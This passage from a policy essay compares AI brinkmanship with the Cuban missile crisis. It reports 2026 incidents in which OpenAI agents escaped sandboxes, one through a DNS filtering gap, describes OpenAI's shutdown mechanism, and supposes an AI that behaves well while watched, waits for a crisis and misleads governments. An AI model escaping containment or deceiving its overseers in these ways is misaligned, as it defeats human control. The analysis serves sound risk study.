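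OpenAI began the two-week pause because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and because early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach "Critical", the highest category of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended.

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and let some resume under tighter controls. This is close to the stepwise control that brinkmanship needs, though OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The pause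 therefore gave OpenAI time to take precautions, after which development continued.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an AI agent was training on a search task with access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which matches internet names to addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and people began investigating three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the company stopped the run after two and a half hours.

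OpenAI later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. 日本時事新聞 reports that the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce the wider halt until 25 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's service for outside programmers kept running. OpenAI decided to replace the affected training run with a new one rather than restart it.

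In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a research job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop as well.

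The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours in September are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds is counted from an authorized order to stop, while the earlier figure included the time people spent investigating. Detecting a problem and deciding whether to stop could still take much longer than the halt.

A halt also accomplishes less once a model has left its isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, calls the start of everyday use by the company's own staff a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. From then on the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems, so it could do damage that would remain after it stopped.

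AI agents have already done some damage that pausing the model cannot undo. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. 北京商报 also describes OpenAI experiments in which one AI agent passed malicious instructions to the next, much like a computer worm. The company saw this only in simulations and found no effect on the outside world. If it happened on the open internet, the instructions could keep spreading after the developer had shut down the first agent.

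The two pauses show that a large developer can stop its most advanced training and start again within weeks, but they leave open whether it would do so as part of a bargain, because no rival had demanded either pause and OpenAI was repairing faults in its own security. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again, which suggests that it sees these interruptions as a recurring part of development.

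A dangerous step that is easy to reverse is also easy to repeat. The Soviet Union would have needed weeks to bring its missiles back to Cuba, and American aircraft were watching for them. But a state that paused its automated research in return for a treaty could resume overnight, perhaps without its rival noticing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If outsiders could inspect those documents, it would be somewhat harder to restart in secret.

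### The comparison with a missile launch

Many AI steps are easier to reverse than a missile launch. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas OpenAI stopped a misbehaving agent and resumed its work 11 days later. This difference does not by itself show that AI is better suited to brinkmanship than nuclear weapons are, because the launch is the disaster that both sides in a nuclear crisis are trying to avoid. The equivalent disaster in AI is loss of control, which is at least as hard to reverse because people can by then no longer correct or stop the system.

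The useful comparison is with the steps before a nuclear launch, such as raising an alert level, sending bombers into the air or stopping ships, all of which governments could reverse in 1962. A training run can also be paused, much faster than a fleet can be turned around. Releasing model weights or publishing a method has no real equivalent among the moves of October 1962. It is more like the spread of knowledge about how to build nuclear weapons, which no agreement between governments has ever reversed.

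A player could try to get around this by putting a reversible step in front of an irreversible one. Instead of threatening to publish its model, the weak state might leave the weights on poorly protected computers and promise to secure them once the sanctions end. Thieves could then take the model at any time, without the state deciding to release it. Hendrycks and colleagues urge governments to protect weights from such thieves. The state would be neglecting that protection on purpose and could restore it in a day. This is much closer to Schelling's brinkmanship than the threat to publish was.

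Theft of an AI model's weights may leave no trace. If the chance of theft is 2% a week, the chance that someone has already stolen them is 18% after ten weeks and about half after 35. The richer countries would then be making concessions to protect weights that others might already have, so each week without a detected theft would give them less reason to concede. In October 1962, by contrast, each day without war left both governments with as much to save as before.

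## Who controls escalation

Brinkmanship needs a danger that nobody fully controls. If the leading state could guarantee that its automated research would stay safe, its rival would have no catastrophe to fear. Weak control therefore does not by itself distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, and the comparison depends on which part of the danger is uncontrolled.

In Schelling's chess game, White chooses whether to stay across the centre line, and a die roll determines whether disaster follows. If the referee kept rolling whatever the players did, both would be in more danger than before, and Black would gain nothing by moving back. A player seeking leverage therefore has to control the level of risk well enough to lower it after a concession, while leaving to chance whether disaster happens at that level. In AI competition, a player could easily have too little control over the risk.

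### Chance and choice in nuclear crises

Researchers disagree about how much control leaders lose even in a nuclear crisis. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue that Schelling's theory leaves out the people who make the decisions. Two aircraft may collide, or a crew may fire without permission, but a nuclear war begins only if somebody then decides to respond with nuclear weapons. They replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and must still choose whether to climb back up or go further down.

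If leaders keep that choice, the credibility problem seems to return, since a rational leader would never choose mutual destruction. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders under stress are not reliably rational, and they describe three ways in which chance enters a crisis:

- **Accidents.** In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that scrambled in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles, because standard alert procedures required it.
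- **Loss of self-control.** A leader may panic, want revenge or believe a false alarm. Anger makes people readier to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious.
- **Loss of control over others.** A commander may act without permission. Or a government may fight a limited war and cross one of its adversary's red lines without knowing it, which leaves the next decision to the adversary.

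An adversary cannot predict any of these, so it has something to fear even though a person makes the final choice.

Appearing out of control can also fail. In 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. He sent eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace and told his adviser Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that he was "out of control". The North Vietnamese concluded that he was calculating and putting on an act. Pauly and McDermott point out that a convincing act might have worked no better, because a target has no reason to give in to a madman unless it trusts him not to attack anyway.

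Their article led to a published discussion, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), in which the political scientist Joshua Rovner doubts that such threats provide much leverage. Leaders tend to see their adversaries as more united and disciplined than they are, so they are likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Rovner also sees no sign that officers who exceeded their orders won concessions for their governments. If anything, they provoked retaliation. He suggests that such threats may neither coerce anyone nor cause escalation. In reply, Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear.

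Jacques Hymans, who introduces the discussion, recalls that the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that leaders lost control of events in 1914. Strategists had long treated the outbreak of the First World War as the main example of such a loss of control. In Trachtenberg's account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chose to give up the search for peace and let events take their course. Other scholars dispute this interpretation. The think tank CNAS (2024) also considers truly inadvertent wars rare, and gives the example of American leaders who held back after Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba.

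Accidental wars may be rare partly because leaders fear them. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that challenge standard ideas about nuclear deterrence, and finds support even in those books for the view that the danger of inadvertent escalation restrains states that could destroy each other. Leverage depends more on that fear than on whether such wars happen, and Trachtenberg himself found the fear among American officials in 1962. But a government that agreed with Trachtenberg about 1914 would be harder to frighten.

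### Submarine B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to escalating the Cuban missile crisis by accident. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, reports that four diesel submarines left the Soviet Arctic for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American warships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow and seems to have thought war might have started.

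In the usual version, Savitsky could fire only if all three senior officers on board agreed. One supported him, but the other, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats this version but calls the details controversial.

The witnesses' accounts are more complicated. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, remembered the confrontation happening underwater. In his account, published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

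Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired close to the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. According to Ketov, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

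That officer may have remembered it differently. Anatoly Leonenko, who was responsible for the torpedo launchers, described Savitsky reaching the control room and ordering the weapon into a tube, according to Peace News, which draws on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. In this version, it was the signalling officer who got stuck, which kept Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see the Americans apologise. Arkhipov then shouted down to stop the preparations.

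None of these three men saw what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he avoided the question of nuclear weapons and left out his own role. The witnesses agree that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. How close he came to firing it is uncertain, as is the story of the three-man vote.

B-59's torpedo, like the hidden warheads in Cuba, gave neither government leverage at the time, but the incident shows the kind of loss of control that brinkmanship depends on. Khrushchev could not have reached Savitsky that night, but the next day he and Kennedy largely ended the confrontation that made such incidents likely.

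### When companies take the steps

In the United States, companies decide how much AI research to automate, whereas in the treaty example so far, the leading state has made that decision. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute contrasts these companies with the scientists of the Manhattan Project and its Soviet equivalent, who worked in isolation imposed by the state. OpenAI itself decided to pause its most advanced training in 2026 and then to resume it. A president who wanted to threaten more automation, or who promised less, might find that the leading company would not cooperate.

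The US government has had some power over AI developers. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the 1950 Defense Production Act that required companies to report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had stayed in force, the government would have learned about a risky step through these reports but couldn't have used them to control it.

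In September 2026, politicians were still proposing much stronger powers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, mentions a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. A president could not count on either in a crisis before it was enacted. Trump also did not seem to want such powers. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that he and some of his main allies opposed drastic limits on AI development. Washington could still put pressure on a company through export controls or government contracts, but these are poorly suited to adjusting a risk from week to week.

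China's government has more formal control over what companies offer to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. But the rules exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public, and automated AI research could take place entirely inside a company. The Communist Party's informal power over Chinese companies probably matters more here than the rules. Beijing could probably order a developer to stop and be obeyed, although it would first have to know what the developer was doing.

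A government can gain leverage even with imperfect control over its companies. Suppose the rival faces a 3% chance of catastrophe if it refuses to sign the treaty. If it signs, the risk falls to zero if the leading state's companies obey their government, but stays at 3% if they do not. With the earlier payoffs, the rival should sign if it thinks the companies are at least 33% likely to obey. If refusing brings only a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, it should sign only if obedience is at least 66% likely. A smaller risk is therefore safer for the leading state, but requires its government to have more reliable control over its companies.

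Leaders tend to overestimate how unified an adversary is, which could worsen escalation. If an American company removed human reviewers from its research to save money, Chinese leaders might see the step as a threat from the US government. They might then retaliate against that government, even though it had not ordered the step and did not know how to reverse it.

### Taking charge in an emergency

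One reply is that governments would take control of the companies if the danger became serious enough, whatever the law said beforehand. There is some precedent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this, but the ruling came about eight weeks later, by which time a crisis as short as the Cuban missile crisis would have ended.

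A government might find it easier to shut down AI research than to run a steel industry, because large data centres are hard to move and need enormous amounts of electricity. Officials who knew where they were could cut the power. A government willing to do this could make a fairly credible promise to stop its companies' research, at least in data centres on its own territory.

A government practising AI brinkmanship would have more trouble *raising* the risk in small steps. Truman wanted the mills to go on working as usual, but this government would need researchers to remove safeguards that many of them consider essential, and then to restore those safeguards on command. Some might refuse or resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could escape human control, even though no government had asked him to make it more dangerous. The government could replace them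 with more obedient staff, but the replacements would probably know less about the systems and be worse at judging how much risk each step added.

A government takeover of AI companies would also send an ambiguous signal. The rival might think the government was preparing to restrain the companies, or that it was starting its own superintelligence project. If the rival believed a superintelligence project was starting, it would have more reason to speed up its own AI development than to sign an agreement.

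### Whether the target can order compliance

A target also needs control to be able to give way. Khrushchev could do so in 1962 because the ship and missile crews obeyed him. His control was incomplete, since the officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba acted without Moscow's permission, and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, refused to let inspectors in. But Khrushchev could remove the missiles without Castro's help, and American forces could watch them leave.

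A government that signed a treaty limiting data centres would have to enforce it against its own companies, which might hide some of their computing or move it abroad. If it doubted it could make them comply, it would also have to doubt that signing would end the danger.

A government that tried but failed to enforce the treaty would look a lot like one that was cheating. Suppose China signs the treaty and a Chinese company secretly continues its research in another country. American officials who think of China as a single disciplined actor will probably blame Beijing. They may then increase the risk further to pressure a government that is already trying to comply.

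This problem's severity depends on what the leading state demands. A government can end its own trade embargo or remove AI from its own weapons without a private developer's cooperation. So the leading state would do better to demand something the rival government controls directly, even if it cares more about what the rival's companies are doing.

### A danger with aims of its own

In a nuclear crisis, both sides can assume that the source of danger has no aims of its own. A radar does not malfunction because one side is about to back down. Rehman points out that even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War was a rudimentary object, whereas an AI system might have a will of its own. Keeping nuclear weapons secure ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

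Unlike a die, an AI system with its own aims could influence the contest. It might behave well under close supervision and wait for a crisis in which people gave it more freedom. It might tell each government that the other was further ahead, because frightened governments would be quicker to remove safeguards. If it expected a treaty to restrict it, it would have a reason to act before the treaty came into force. The leading state's promise to restore human reviewers would then be dangerous too, because the system might act before they returned, just as the rival was conceding. Neither government could set the level of risk if the system was changing it in response to their moves.

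Pressure from a rival might also make an AI system less safe without the system planning it. Rehman worries that if an adversary kept feeding false data to AI in a nuclear command system, this might wear down the safeguards that keep the AI acting as its operators intend, and the AI might become more autonomous and defensive under stress. He thinks nuclear powers may eventually agree to put some kinds of interference off limits for this reason.

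Nuclear crises have also involved independent actors, such as Castro and Savitsky, and Schelling counted third parties among his sources of chance. But both men had lives and countries to lose, and Arkhipov could talk Savitsky out of a mistake by showing him that the Americans were not attacking. If escaping human control served an AI system's goals, trying to escape would not be a mistake by those goals, and better information might only help it succeed. If both governments believed they were dealing with such a system, they would have a strong reason to stop competing and work together against it.

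The evidence that current systems have aims like these is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during testing. Biddle compares these incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and doubts that they show computers acquiring bad intentions. He has a point, since the models were trying to complete tasks people had given them. But a system does not need malice to interfere with a treaty. An agent told to speed up research might treat human reviewers as an obstacle, much as OpenAI's agent in September got around its network filter to finish a search task. No known incident has involved a system taking account of a contest between states.

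### The Chinese ship in 2026

Biddle thinks alarm about rogue AI has distracted people from a more immediate danger. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to prepare an intelligence report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times, they called off the operation after officials found that the model had misidentified the cargo. One source said the false report "almost started a war". Biddle's article and the Straits Times article both rely on CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, so neither independently confirms the other. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

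If the account is accurate, AI can increase the risk of war between nuclear powers while remaining entirely under human control. The chatbot had no aims and, like the faulty radar, produced a false alarm that people nearly acted on before checking it and finding the error. In Pauly and McDermott's terms, the decision-makers still had a choice but almost based it on a misperception.

A government could try to exploit errors in AI reports by relying on unchecked reports during a confrontation and letting its adversary know. The adversary would then have to fear a mistaken attack. This would be nuclear brinkmanship with a new source of accidents, and the threat could be fully effective even if the adversary didn't believe that anyone would ever lose control of an AI system.

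## Slow and uncertain onset

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the two governments might have had only hours to stop the incident from escalating. Nuclear crises can move that fast. On 27 October 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships confronted the Soviet submarine B-59. These incidents gave Kennedy and Khrushchev good reason to settle within a day.

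An AI catastrophe might come with much less urgency or much less warning. People could lose control over many years as they handed more work to AI systems. Or automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows for both. It cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

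In 2026 the change was rapid but had no obvious starting point. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises a November letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six working days of AI labour for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that this has made models improve about twice as fast.

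### How delay weakens a threat

A president who gives way suffers politically right away, but if refusing leads to a catastrophe in ten years, somebody else will probably be in office. American presidents can serve only two four-year terms, whereas China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi Jinping may expect to face the consequences of his decisions for longer. A slow danger might therefore put more pressure on Beijing than on Washington. Leaders care about what happens after they leave, but probably less than about the next election or party congress.

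Even a far-sighted leader can put off conceding when the risk builds slowly. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning and −990 for disaster, a 1% daily risk of disaster means an expected loss of about 9.9 for each day of waiting, almost as much as winning is worth. If the risk is half a percentage point a year, the expected loss is about 0.014 a day. The leader can always justify waiting one more day, and in the meantime the other side may change its demands or researchers may find a way to make the systems safer. Schelling wanted pressure to be slow enough for an adversary to comply in time, but pressure this slow gives the adversary no reason to comply today.

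In 1962 the two governments also faced a decision at the same time. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day. The leading state in the treaty example can set a deadline too, by announcing that it will automate its research in three months. But if it has already automated a quarter of the work, the danger may be much the same the day after the deadline as the day before.

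Dividing the danger into small steps makes it even easier to ignore. Suppose the leading state automates its research in twelve monthly steps, each of which adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. A rival with a critical risk of 1% should sign to avoid the whole 3%. But if it judges each step separately, it will find each one tolerable and never sign. Larger steps would be harder to ignore but more likely to provoke an attack.

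### Nuclear winter rather than nuclear war

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, two security researchers at Stanford, objected to the nuclear comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, published the following year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They think it relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger, in which everything happens at once. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and disrupts the global climate and food supply. The effects would be complex and uncertain, and one failure would lead to another. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

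Nuclear winter also resembles an AI catastrophe in that it could ruin the country that started the war even if nobody fired back, just as an uncontrolled AI system could harm the country that built it. But a nuclear winter would begin with a nuclear war, which everyone would notice and governments could prevent by not firing. The AI harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe, such as disinformation, polarisation and fake media, do not begin with such an event. A government could hardly offer to end them in return for a treaty, because millions of people and many companies contribute to them.

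These harms are also much milder than loss of control, which might still happen suddenly. The essay therefore describes the damage AI is already doing better than it describes the disaster that a player seeking leverage would threaten.

### The dispute over red lines

Governments often deal with gradual danger by drawing a red line, a stated threshold that should trigger a response if a rival crosses it. The dispute over red lines for AI has mostly been about threats to sabotage a rival's project, but it applies to any threat that depends on recognising when AI development has become too dangerous.

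Delaney sees no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. A nuclear strike is a single event, but even the most popular candidate for an AI red line, automated AI research, comes in degrees. The United States could gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs without giving China a clear occasion to intervene. Strategists call this salami-slicing. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water but dips their feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight.

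David Abecassis makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sets three conditions for a useful red line. Nobody should be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the other side must be able to see the crossing, and both sides must know where the line is. A line at fully automated research does badly on all three. AI's help to researchers increases smoothly, and by the time AI systems are doing all the work, a government may have almost no time left to respond.

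An earlier line also has problems. A company that trains a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, so a government could not ban one without restricting the other. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can greatly extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools or further instruction. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could see those more easily, but a line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

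Hendrycks and Khoja defend drawing the line at automated research. They distinguish AI systems that assist researchers from a huge fleet that designs the next generation entirely on its own, and they think such a fleet would clearly justify disruption. Abecassis fears that the fleet could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections. If the line proved too late, inspections and other transparency measures could help states enforce an earlier one.

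They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts also enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but say governments could start with a roughly defined line and clarify it through regular talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show where the line was. Delaney acknowledges much of this, and adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

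Ambiguity works in these examples because the act is easy to notice. Everyone can tell that a power grid has failed or a jet has crossed a border, and only the response is uncertain. With AI research, the other government may also be unsure what has happened.

Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to apply the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. People still supervised the company's AI systems in August, so it had not crossed the line, but it is unclear whether a rival should act at 60%, at 90%, or only when the last supervisor leaves. The most visible responses in September 2026 were appeals. Several heads of state called for control of frontier AI models, and Brakel's *Statement* (2026) urged immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked governments for similar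 limits.

AI researchers also disagree about red lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on whether a red line would help. One pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the danger people fear. A test score is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being able to start an intelligence explosion. Another worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would do nothing. Almost all favoured more transparency. The sample was small and not random, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

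Brinkmanship does not require a red line, since Schelling's slope has no marked edge. Gradual progress is therefore a bigger problem for a government that threatens to respond to a particular act than for one that manipulates a shared risk. But one of Schelling's climbers can see the other walking downhill on purpose, whereas if a leading state's AI systems are taking over more of its research every month anyway, its rival may not notice that the latest increase was meant as pressure. To make the pressure clear, the leading state would have to do something that obviously departed from the trend, such as publicly dismissing all its human reviewers at once.

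### The speed dilemma

Delaney argues that if AI advances too fast, China may not see American superintelligence coming. If it advances too slowly, China can keep up, and the United States may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would give China time to notice and respond, and still give it reason to be afraid.

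A similar problem affects leverage from loss of control. Suppose that refusing the leading state's treaty brings a 3% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over some period, and that the treaty takes three months to come into force. Signing then removes only the risk that falls after those three months. The table shows how much risk signing removes for a leader who counts all future harm and for one who counts only harm in the next four years.

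| Period over which the 3% risk falls | Risk removed, counting all future harm | Risk removed, counting the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0% | 0% |
| Six months | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Four years | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Twenty years | 3.0% | 0.6% |

With a critical risk of 1%, both leaders should refuse if the danger passes within a month, because the treaty would come too late. Both should sign in the middle two cases. When the risk is spread over twenty years, only the far-sighted leader should sign.

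So a fast catastrophe makes the threat ineffective whoever is in charge, while a slow one does so mainly when leaders are short-sighted or expect somebody to solve the problem first. The fast case is more troubling because the risk of losing control is probably greatest when capabilities grow extremely quickly. The leading state would then have the least time to bargain just when it had the most danger to use as leverage. It could make its threat well in advance, but its rival would have to believe in a sudden jump in capabilities that nobody had yet seen.

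### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection written with colleagues, that the slow approach to AGI is the main danger. In this period, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have, what they intend or what their limits are. They will tend to assume the worst, and some may decide to strike before they fall behind. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

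A faster and more open race could shorten this period. Kreps also expects that once AGI arrives, governments could use it to simulate a crisis, estimate how an adversary would interpret a blockade, or trace the effects of sanctions before imposing them. If rivals used compatible simulations, their forecasts might become similar enough to prevent some misunderstandings. Her argument for speed assumes that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress through published evaluations and signs of how much computing power each is using.

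That assumption may not hold in a race. Kreps acknowledges that a state which reveals its progress loses out if its rival stays secretive. In interviews by Field and colleagues, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that accurate information can also make closely matched rivals more reckless.

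Her historical example can be read another way. The United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, so most of the crises she mentions happened after the new weapon had arrived. A combination of secure second-strike forces, communication and experience later reduced the danger. If AGI followed the same pattern, reaching it sooner would only bring the dangerous years forward.

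Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Experts quoted in Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) think that superintelligent AI could arrive as early as next year. If they are right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so shortening it further would achieve little.

In the next chapter of the same collection, Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thinks speed is a cause of the danger. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside experts now often get days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

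He also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems react to each other and do serious damage before people can intervene. Brinkmanship depends on pauses in which leaders can understand what is happening and back down, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, and a flash war would remove those pauses.

Brundage has the stronger case for the next few years. Shortening the ambiguous period would help only if states became more open while racing, and the pressure to win gives them reasons to be more secretive. But Kreps is right that a long period of uncertainty has risks too. A slower pace would be safer mainly if governments used the extra time to inspect each other's projects and agree on limits.

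### Would a smaller accident create a crisis?

An accident that killed many people but left society intact might make a slow danger feel urgent. AI researchers call such an accident a warning shot. It would persuade some doubters and give governments a shared date from which to act. Tan gives three examples: a trading system that sets off a financial collapse while pursuing higher returns, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and terrorists who use a published model to make a new pathogen.

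Tan doubts that any of these would stop the race. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected does not change the decision, because the fear of ruin cancels out in his model. An accident would help only if it led governments to adopt the prize-sharing or penalties he recommends.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions, that the winner takes everything and that a rival will deploy if the player waits. A frightening accident could undermine the second assumption by making each side think the other might now hold back.

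An accident could slow the race somewhat even under both of Tan's assumptions. He treats an accident as news about how bad a catastrophe would be, but it might also show that AGI is less likely to be safe than players thought. If deployment costs 1 and players lower their estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 50%, the smallest prize that makes them rush to deploy rises from 1.25 to 2. They become more cautious because an unsafe AGI is less likely to deliver the prize. The fear of ruin still doesn't affect their choice.

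An accident's effect on cooperation would depend on whose system caused it. If a Chinese system cut power to hospitals, American developers might conclude that they had to win because China was careless. An accident in their own laboratory would make that harder to believe. A disaster involving systems from both countries would probably encourage cooperation the most.

The Cuban missile crisis was a warning shot. Brundage notes that the superpowers developed nuclear hotlines only after it showed them how easily they could miscalculate. They also agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The crisis made their competition safer but did not end it, and both kept building missiles.

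The escapes of OpenAI's models in 2026 had similar results on a smaller scale. The company improved its defences and then resumed its work. Nobody died, so these incidents are weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster.

A serious accident would not necessarily help anyone seeking leverage. If it frightened both sides equally, both would be more eager to end the danger and neither would gain an advantage. The leading state's rival might be more willing to sign a treaty, but the leading state would also find it harder to threaten further danger, because its own leaders and public would want to stop too.

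## Signalling among many actors

Even if the leading state's public let it keep up the pressure, its rival would still have to work out what the pressure was for. In brinkmanship, the threatener has to signal enough resolve to convince the target that it will keep running the risk. It also has to state its demand and what will end the pressure.

In a television address on 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, demanded that the Soviet Union remove its "offensive weapons" under United Nations supervision, and promised to lift the blockade once the weapons were gone. Sending the ships showed resolve because it was dangerous. But the demand was less clear than it sounded. After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the two governments argued for about three weeks over whether his light bombers also counted as offensive weapons.

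### How Washington and Moscow communicated

Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew whom to write to, and their officers had a rough understanding of each other's alert levels. When the American command for bombers and long-range missiles went to its second-highest alert, its commander, General Thomas Power, gave orders in uncoded radio messages, so Soviet listeners could understand them. He apparently did not ask the White House first, so Moscow received a signal that Kennedy had not chosen to send. Two days later the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California because the test was already scheduled.

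The letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev were slow and confusing. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. His letter took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second, stiffer letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him.

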